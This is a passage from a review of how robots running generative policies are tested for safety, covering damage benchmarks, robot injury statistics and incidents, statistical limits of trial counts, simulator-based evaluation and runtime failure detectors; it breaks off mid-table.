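*F*∥ adds up the contact forces along the direction in which a part is accelerating, which are large in a knock or a drop. *F*⊥ adds up the forces at right angles to it, which capture squeezing and pressing. The weights α and β account for objects that withstand one kind of force better than the other. *E* is the load the part can take without harm, and Λ controls how fast damage builds up beyond that, so an egg gets a low *E* and a high Λ. The software calculates heat and water damage similarly, by counting degrees outside a safe temperature range or droplets touching the object beyond the number it tolerates. It sets the object's overall health to that of its most damaged part.

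The benchmark has 32 tasks, most of which offer a tempting shortcut that does damage. Balaji and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GR00T, a VLA, on several of them without any extra training:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
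| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The paper reports 30 runs per task, but all its percentages are multiples of four, which fits 25 runs better, with each run counting for 4%. Users have to set each object's tolerances by hand, and one damage event is enough to disqualify a run, so somewhat looser tolerances could change these numbers a lot. Still, the gap on the first four tasks is large enough that a completion rate is hard to accept as evidence of safety.

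Some of the damage that policies do comes from the demonstrations they are trained on. People who steer a simulated robot normally get no sign that they are pressing too hard, and a bottle may fall out of sight behind the furniture. Balaji and colleagues showed some operators live health bars, and policies trained on those operators' demonstrations did less damage. Removing damaging demonstrations from the training data also helped. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every run, but only 35% of the runs left all objects with a health score above 95.

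They then moved two versions of a flow-matching policy from the simulator to a physical Franka arm. The arm had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop, with ten trials of each task per version. The version trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, for example by toppling a bottle or wetting the laptop. Filtering the damaging demonstrations out of the training data reduced this to 15%, and task completion rose from 70% to 75%. Both versions received the positions of objects directly instead of camera images, so the trials didn't test for damage caused by misreading a scene.

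The choice of starting noise also affects damage. In simulation, Balaji and colleagues trained a separate model to choose the cereal-box policy's starting noise, with a penalty for damage, without changing the policy's own network. The share of runs completed without damage rose from 13% to 33%, but the other two-thirds still failed or damaged something. None of these experiments measured injury to a person.

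### Official figures on injuries at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths over 26 years. The coding system for fatal injuries has no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each match by hand. This search would probably miss a death that an official described only as "caught in machine".

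Stationary robots account for 34 of the deaths. In 32 cases, the description mentions a robot hitting or trapping the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a typical case from March 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, asked the operator to restart them, and watched two complete cycles to check the repair. During the third cycle, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and its arm came down on the employee's head. The arm's path was predictable, but that did not protect the employee inside the cell with the power on.

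For injuries that people survived, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

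That count is certainly too low. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that employers file these reports only for an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The data also leave out 22 of the 54 US states and territories, because those run their own safety programmes. Michigan is one of them, and six of the 41 deaths Layne found happened there.

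Compensation claims include milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* puts the total cost of robot-related claims at more than $8.3 million. About 58% of the claims came from contact with objects or equipment, and 21% came from overexertion and similar strain. A limit on contact force would not prevent the strain injuries. Three-quarters of the claims involved robot arms designed to share a workspace with people. This doesn't show that sharing a space is more dangerous than working beside a fenced robot, because nobody knows how many hours people spent doing each.

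These statistics are good evidence about how industrial robots hurt people, but they provide practically no evidence about generative policies, because they all stop in 2022 or earlier and *Diffusion Policy* appeared in 2023. CDC's overview *Robotics in the Workplace*, still online in 2026, gives Layne's count, which ends in 2017.

### Recent cases

The best-known accident of 2026 happened on 1 June, at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, China. A Unitree G1 humanoid was performing kung-fu moves when it kicked a boy in the stomach. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the performance as a programmed sequence and cites the organisers, who said the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need hospital treatment. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working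 "as intended".

The boy's parents dispute part of this. They allege that staff were operating the robot and then offered no help, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. In either version, the kick was a movement that someone had programmed or commanded, not the output of a generative policy, and more distance between the robot and the audience would have prevented the injury.

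Kowal also mentions a humanoid that hit a child in the face during a dance show in March, again without serious injury. Kowal doesn't establish what controlled that robot.

*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), a report on the news site iNews24, describes a fatal accident during a test of robotic pallet-loading equipment at an Ottogi SF plant in South Korea on 21 September. After a fault, staff stopped the equipment, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave. They apparently didn't notice that a contractor in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The equipment restarted and crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. Police and the labour ministry were investigating. The report doesn't indicate that the equipment used a generative policy, and the sequence of events closely resembles the maintenance deaths in Layne's study.

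The most relevant dispute for new humanoids is a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a US federal court in November 2025. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Figure's humanoids run learned policies, but the skull-fracture claim is about how hard the robot can hit. If the claim is true, changing the policy would not remove the danger unless something else limited the robot's speed and force.

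None of these cases is a confirmed injury caused by a generative policy, but this is only weak evidence that such policies are safe. So few robots use them that most accidents would involve programmed industrial machines even if generative policies were far more dangerous per hour of operation.

### No injury rate for robots, but one for driverless cars

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a count of operating hours, and both are missing for robots with generative policies. Without the hours, one known injury could mean a rate of one in 10,000 hours or one in 10 million. In Layne's figures, deaths stayed at seven to nine in each roughly five-year period, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Each robot may have become safer, but the study has no figure for how many hours Americans worked near robots.

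Injuries outside work are even easier to miss. The boy in Urumqi was a spectator, so a similar accident in the United States would not appear in the workplace injury reports. Someone who gets a burn from a household robot may tell only a doctor, or nobody. News reports fill some of this gap, but journalists favour accidents that someone filmed, and dramatic accidents, such as a humanoid kicking a child, get far more attention than injuries like a crushed finger.

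Researchers have much better accident data for driverless cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calculates its injury rates over hundreds of millions of miles. Researchers can compare those rates with the rates for human drivers on similar roads. Even that distance is short for measuring the rarest harms. Human driving in the United States results in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have only a few deaths over that distance.

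Robot makers could count operating hours in the same way, but an hour is a less uniform measure than a mile. A robot folding towels in an empty room poses little danger, while one carrying boiling water past children could scald them. If both kinds of hours were added together, more towel folding would make the robot look safer even if it carried water no more safely.

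## What trial runs and simulators can show before release

The robot in Rachman and colleagues' example makes 10,000 movements a day, so it would need a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to make only one mistake a day. Developers can check this rate before release by running the robot many times and counting the failures, but that takes far more runs than most laboratories do.

### What a clean record proves

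Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a robot with any higher failure rate would have failed at least once with more than 95% probability:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

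After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 mistakes a day for the robot in the example. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If the robot fails *k* times, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, to certify learned policies. A single failure raises the bound by more than half:

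| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

The 95% here is the level of confidence in the bound, and deciding what failure rate is acceptable is a separate step. After 20 trials without a failure, someone can say they are "95% confident" in a robot and mean only that it probably fails less than 14% of the time.

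Black and colleagues' physical tests of real-time chunking took about 3.5 minutes per run. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take 1,750 hours. Twenty robots working around the clock could finish them in under four days, if people could reset the scenes fast enough. Showing a failure rate of one in a million would take the same robots about a year.

### How a changed kitchen breaks the bound

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Movements within one run are not independent, because they share the same table and lighting, and one mistake tends to lead to another. A tester who counted each movement as a separate trial would reach 30,000 much sooner, but the formula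 would no longer apply.

Suppose a company tests a robot ten times in each of ten kitchens and sees no failures. For faults that occur at random, this counts as 100 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. For faults that depend on the kitchen, such as camera errors caused by a worktop, it counts as closer to ten trials. Even if the robot failed in 26% of kitchens, the company would have a 5% chance of choosing ten where it didn't. If the company ran all 100 trials in one kitchen, it would learn almost nothing about other kitchens.

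A small change in a robot's surroundings can sharply reduce its success rate. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping objects. It succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions and about 10% of the time after they changed the table height. Having a person stand close to the table made almost no difference. No bound calculated from trials at the original height could have predicted the drop.

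A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety when a team has tested many versions. A policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first with no failures, it has a 62% chance of releasing one. The team therefore needs to report the versions that failed as well, or run a new set of trials on the chosen version.

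### How careful laboratories run trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, is a good example of how to run hardware trials. The team tested whether pretraining a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks makes it better at a new task than training on that task alone. They ran 1,800 trials on physical two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They tested each combination of physical task, policy and test condition 50 times.

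A researcher who knows which policy is new may place an apple slightly more conveniently for it, or count a near miss as a success. The Toyota team therefore hid from the people running the trials which policy was in control. The team tested every policy on the same starting scene, in random order, before moving to the next scene, so that a change in lighting during the day would affect all the policies about equally. To reset a scene, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched a reference picture laid over it.

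Operators scored each run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of the runs, and the success results differed by 2.31%. That difference matters little when comparing policies that succeed 50% and 70% of the time, but scoring errors of that size would hide a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning did better overall, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The study is therefore good evidence about training methods, but we can infer little from it about how often a finished product would hurt someone.

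Most robotics experiments are much smaller. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with ten trials and about 10 with 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026). The Toyota team sees a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring noise. Large projects don't always report enough to rule this out. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that RoboArena, which runs blind comparisons at seven institutions, publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

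### Stopping a comparison early

Researchers comparing two policies want to stop running trials as soon as the answer is clear, but a standard test doesn't allow this. Its 5% risk of a false positive applies only if they fix the number of trials in advance and check the results once, at the end. If they check after every trial and stop at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive, and the overall risk rises above 5%.

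*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sequential test that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials, one for each policy. They first choose a maximum number of pairs, say 50, and a total risk of a false positive, say 5%. The test spreads this risk evenly across the pairs, allowing a total of 0.1% by the first pair and 0.4% by the fourth. Before the experiment starts, a computer calculates which scores are lopsided enough to justify stopping after each pair.

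For example, if two policies are equally good, the chance that the new one succeeds in its first four trials while the old one fails all four is at most 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, which is just within the 0.4% allowed by then. If the new policy led by three successes to two after five pairs of trials, the researcher would have to keep testing.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to trials on physical robots. The two carrot comparisons used open-source VLAs.

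| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per side | Pairs needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

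In the first two comparisons, most of the trials were unnecessary. In the last two, 100 trials per side were too few, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would have taken about 500. Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a later sequential test that uses partial-progress scores and needs about 45% fewer hardware trials. One comparison took 18 trials with this test, down from 80 with pass-or-fail scores.

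A sequential test can show that a new policy is better than the old one, but not that it is good enough. Even if a company released ten policies in a row, each clearly better than the last, the tenth might still drop one glass in fifty.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator's success rate can be wrong by an unknown amount. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the error with paired runs, in which the policy attempts the same task with the same object on the physical robot and in simulation. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average score is

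$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average score *f* over *N* simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real score *Y* and the simulated score over *n* paired runs. For example, if a policy scores 80% in 1,000 simulated runs, and its real scores average 12 points lower than its simulated ones in 60 paired runs, the estimate is 68%.

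The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 60 real runs. Adding simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores, *Y* − *f*, varies less from run to run than *Y* does. If the two scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. In one test, they measured how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The method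 needed over a quarter fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed for the same precision.

For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help at all. π0 did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in performance that remained. Safety testing will probably run into the same problem with a policy that is nearly ready for release, because its few failures may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

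Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point. In the tests with π0, it had almost stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulated runs, because the remaining uncertainty came from the paired runs. A 16-point interval is also far too wide to check a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Testing a policy inside a video model

Physics simulators take a lot of work to set up, and they simulate soft objects, liquids and people poorly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Google's video generator Veo 2, fine-tuned on robot recordings. The model receives the robot's planned poses and an image of the scene, and generates the images the robot's four cameras would record next. The policy uses those images to compute its next actions, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video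 and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 runs on physical two-armed robots, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low.

The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes, then recreated the changes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of conditions. The ranking error was 0.06, or about 6 percentage points. This is the average, across conditions, of the largest difference in real success rate between a condition and any other that the simulator put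 in the wrong order relative to it.

Another video simulator, Ctrl-World, had the opposite bias. In tests reported in *BWM* (2026), it overstated success on physical robots by 28 points on average, ranging from 4 to 48 depending on the task. A developer therefore needs real runs to find out whether a video simulator overstates or understates success.

Video models may be more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for measuring how often it happens. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to it, and when told to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside. The team then staged both scenes with props, so that nobody had to put a hand near a moving arm, and the physical robot did the same things.

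If such a search finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence. Veo sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and it has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, so it could miss a crushed finger. It could also miss a fire from a pan left on a hot stove, because the pan takes longer to catch fire than the eight seconds simulated.

### Predicting what will break a policy

Majumdar and colleagues go a step further and predict the effect of a change without running the policy through the task, even in simulation. They call this predictive red teaming, after the practice of having a team look for weaknesses as an enemy would. Their method works as follows:

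1. An image editor changes photographs from the start of normal runs, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy's own network converts each edited image into a list of numbers, its internal summary of the scene. The software measures how far this summary is from the most similar ones in the training data.
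3. The software flags an image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of normal images it flags matches the policy's known failure rate, about 35% here.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that the software does not flag. If it flags 90 out of 100, the prediction is 10%.

The researchers checked the predictions for two diffusion policies under twelve changes, with at least 20 physical runs for each policy and change. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Some of this error is noise in the physical results, since a success rate measured over 20 runs can easily be off by that much. The method ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, and identified table height as a serious weakness.

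Developers can use this ranking to decide where to collect more data. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most, which were blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Retraining one policy with these demonstrations made it two to seven times as successful under those changes. It also became two to five times as successful under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no new data.

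The method can't detect changes that don't show in a picture, such as filling a jug that looks the same full or empty. In the edited images, new lighting doesn't move the shadows, and an added object may look inconsistent across cameras. The method also examines only the first moment of a run, so it can miss problems that start later.

The larger problem for safety is that it predicts success at the task, not safe behaviour. The finding that a person near the table barely affected the success rate means only that the robot grasped objects about as often with someone there. The arm could have passed a centimetre from the person's face in every run without changing the score.

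### Severe failures need their own tests

A success rate counts a dropped sponge and a spilled pan of boiling water as the same failure. It can also miss harm, as it did in the simulated microwave tasks. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a release check that counts some of these outcomes separately. To pass, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of grasps, drop objects in no more than 3% of runs and have no collisions. It must also meet limits on speed and missed grasps. This is better than a single score, but a 3% drop rate is far more dangerous with kitchen knives than with sponges. Even having no collisions in *n* runs shows only that the collision rate is probably below 3/*n*.

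Ordinary trials are also least likely to include severe failures. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in every 100,000 runs. A study with 1,800 physical runs, as many as Toyota's, would have less than a 2% chance of including even one such injury. If 10,000 households each used the robot ten times a day, an injury would happen about once a day. In practice, the study's chance would be even lower, because laboratories keep people out of the robot's way.

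Staging a dangerous situation takes fewer trials than waiting for it to happen. Suppose someone's hand enters the arm's path in one run out of 1,000. If the robot avoids a dummy hand in 300 staged trials, the chance that it hits a hand in its path is probably below 1%, which puts the overall rate below 1 in 100,000 runs. Ordinary trials would need about 300,000 runs without a collision to show the same thing. The calculation assumes that the dummy behaves like a real hand. It also depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which has to come from records of how people use the robot. Gao and colleagues call for exposure counts and dedicated tests to support claims about rare events. Staged trials can cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

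### Why a retrained policy needs new trials

A bound from trials applies only to the network that was tested, and retraining can introduce faults even when it improves average performance. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time after fine-tuning, much less often than before. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position before time ran out.

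Training again on the same data can also change what a policy does, as changing the random seed did in the Push-T experiments. The Toyota team's uncertainty estimates don't include this variation, because training and testing enough copies would have been very expensive. After finishing the trials, the team also discovered that an error in their code had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect with a smaller experiment in simulation.

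Developers can save the scenes in which earlier versions failed and run every new version through them. This takes little effort and catches old faults that come back, but it may miss new faults that appear in other scenes. Each new version also needs new paired runs, in simulation and on the real robot, to correct the simulator, because the simulator's error depends partly on the policy. A safety case that relies on trials therefore has to identify the version tested, and a company that updates its robots monthly needs new evidence for each update.

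## Tests of detectors that warn of failure during a run

A failure detector is meant to identify a run that is about to go wrong. Trials before release can't do this, because they only estimate how often a policy fails. The detector computes a score at regular intervals, usually once per action chunk, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Designers can compute the score from four main sources. The policy's input (camera images and joint readings) shows whether the scene resembles those in successful runs. Its internal activations, the numbers the network computes between image and action, show how it has encoded the scene. The actions it outputs show whether the plan is steady or keeps changing, and a video of the run so far shows whether the robot is making progress on the task.

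### Setting the alarm threshold

Successful runs are easier to collect than failures, so most designers set the threshold from successes alone, by conformal prediction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use a common version. An engineer takes *n* successful runs that the detector has not trained on, notes the highest score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

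$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and a target of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm.

With ten runs, *k* would be 11, but there is no eleventh score. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have collected. For any one set, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

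None of this limits how many failures a detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 5% target by raising alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it would also raise them in only 5% of failed runs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its detector is not guaranteed to catch failures, and that such a guarantee would require calibrating it on recorded failures.

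Also, "successful" usually means only that the robot completed the task. In Balaji and colleagues' simulated housework, for example, most completed runs did some damage. A detector calibrated on all the completed runs would treat damage as normal, and conformal prediction would then guarantee that the detector rarely raised an alarm about it.

### Comparing successive plans

Agia and colleagues' detector, Sentinel, runs two monitors side by side. The faster one, called STAC, makes use of the overlap between action chunks:

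1. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk before the policy plans another. The old and new chunks therefore contain two plans for the same moments.
2. STAC samples a whole batch of chunks each time and measures how much the two batches differ over the overlap. With batches, a single unusual draw of noise doesn't look like a change of plan.
3. It adds up these differences from the start of the run, and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold.

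The slower monitor sends video frames of the run so far to a vision-language model, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Given a single image instead of video frames, it labelled every run a failure, including the successful ones.

In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. STAC raised an alarm in 99% of the failed runs and 7% of the successful ones. Detectors that compared camera features with those from earlier successes flagged every successful run, because the boxes looked unfamiliar even when the policy closed them. But STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly followed a consistent plan that didn't work. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, and raised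 the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Agia and colleagues also used 20 recorded runs of a physical robot pushing a chair, half of them failures. STAC caught eight of the ten failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. Alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. Catching all ten is encouraging, but a detector that misses a quarter of failures would still do so about 6% of the time. Sentinel's threshold for this task came from only ten successful runs.

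Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a drawback of adding up scores from the start of a run in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, so their length alone makes their totals high. A detector can then achieve high accuracy by flagging, rather late, that the robot is taking too long.

### Looking for unfamiliar scenes

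*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns its score from successful runs only. In its most consistent version, a flow-matching network learns to turn observations from successful runs into ordinary Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to come out as numbers too large for such noise, and the score is the sum of their squares. The warning threshold varies over the run because normal scores also vary.

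Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on a physical two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. In some simulated runs, they moved the camera up 10 centimetres partway through to imitate a bump. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. With the best score for each setting, accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the robot.

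FAIL-Detect took about 0.04 seconds to compute its score at each check, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it had to sample 256 chunks. STAC also usually raised its alarm after the average successful run would have finished.

On the physical robot, some detectors calibrated on familiar scenes flagged every run when the towel was crumpled or had a new colour. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs in these changed scenes were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but a company can't collect such runs for every scene its robots will encounter in homes.

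Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, addresses false alarms of this kind by requiring two warnings at once. To score the input, it uses a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to match its outputs on successful runs. Their outputs differ when an observation is unfamiliar. To score the actions, FIPER samples a batch of chunks and measures their entropy, which is low when the samples form tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart, and high when the samples scatter. It adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.

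Across three simulated and two physical tasks, FIPER reached an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for STAC. It raised its alarms after 30% of the time limit on average, against 35% and 42%. Römer and colleagues also varied the threshold and tried raising an alarm when either warning appeared:

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm, share of time limit |
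|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both warnings | Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both warnings | Simple quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either warning | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The headline result comes from the third row, whose threshold has no conformal guarantee and flagged about a third of successful runs. The thresholds with a guarantee flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, still above their targets of 1% to 10%. This is probably because the tests included successes in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and because each physical task had only ten calibration runs.

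Römer and colleagues suggest the "either warning" rule for cases where a failure could endanger people. That seems right in principle, but few people would keep using a robot that stopped in more than half of the runs it would otherwise have completed successfully.

### Reading the policy's activations

A VLA computes its activations anyway, so a detector that reads them needs little extra computing. SAFE, a detector from 2025, is a small network trained on activations from both successful and failed runs. Its training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements before anything went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the grasp also counts as an example of failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this makes it harder for the detector to distinguish normal movements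 from failures.

Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, also learns only from whether each run failed, but uses that information differently. It trains the most suspicious moment of a failed run to score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in the score during each failed run, and trains the average score after that point to be higher than the average before it. On a physical arm running π0.5, these were the accuracies, in per cent:

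| Detector | Cube tasks, seen | Cube tasks, unseen | Kitchen tasks, seen | Kitchen tasks, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score | 69.9 | 66.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| SAFE | 99.2 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

"Unseen" tasks are ones the detector had not trained on. SAFE's drop from 99.2% to 79.7% on cube tasks suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the training tasks. The results are averages over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for a robot meant to work unattended.

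Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, read something more specific from the activations, namely how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time left and fit a linear function, called a probe, from activations to that fraction. During a run, the score is the fraction the probe predicts minus the fraction a typical run would have left:

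$$s(t) = \hat\zeta(t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

Here ζ̂ is the probe's prediction and *T̄* is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe predicts that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The method needs no failed runs, and its probe has only about 2,000 parameters.

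### Using only the emitted actions

ActProbe, developed by Huang and colleagues, predicts failure without reading the policy's activations, which many companies won't let customers do, or sampling extra chunks, which takes time. It computes two numbers from each new chunk: how much it differs from the previous chunk where they overlap, and how large its commands are overall. The size of the commands is useful because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small recurrent network combines these numbers with the elapsed time and the task description, and outputs a probability of failure. Each check takes about 3 milliseconds. Unlike STAC, ActProbe trains on failed runs as well as successful ones.

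Huang and colleagues tested how well each detector could tell failed runs from successful ones using only the first quarter of each run. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On tasks the detectors had not been trained on, ActProbe averaged 73.8% and the strongest version of SAFE averaged 64.8%. Both did better than guessing, so early warning is possible, but even ActProbe misordered about one pair in four.

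Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe, a detector trained on simulated runs of an arm, on a physical Unitree humanoid with two unfamiliar tasks. It classified 6 of 12 runs correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was right more often, would have been correct for at least 6 runs of each task. Huang and colleagues present the transfer as successful because SAFE classified only 2 and 3 runs correctly, and a single-sample version of STAC 0 and 1. But the result gives no reason to rely on ActProbe on a new robot without retraining or recalibrating it.

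### Accuracy and computing cost on the same runs

Most detectors do best in their own designers' tests, so a comparison on shared runs is more useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, across six tasks. They also designed the progress probe, so this isn't a neutral comparison either, but it does include two competitors that slightly beat it on the tasks that all the detectors had seen:

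| Detector | Watches | Trained on failures? | AUROC, all tasks seen | AUROC, unseen tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
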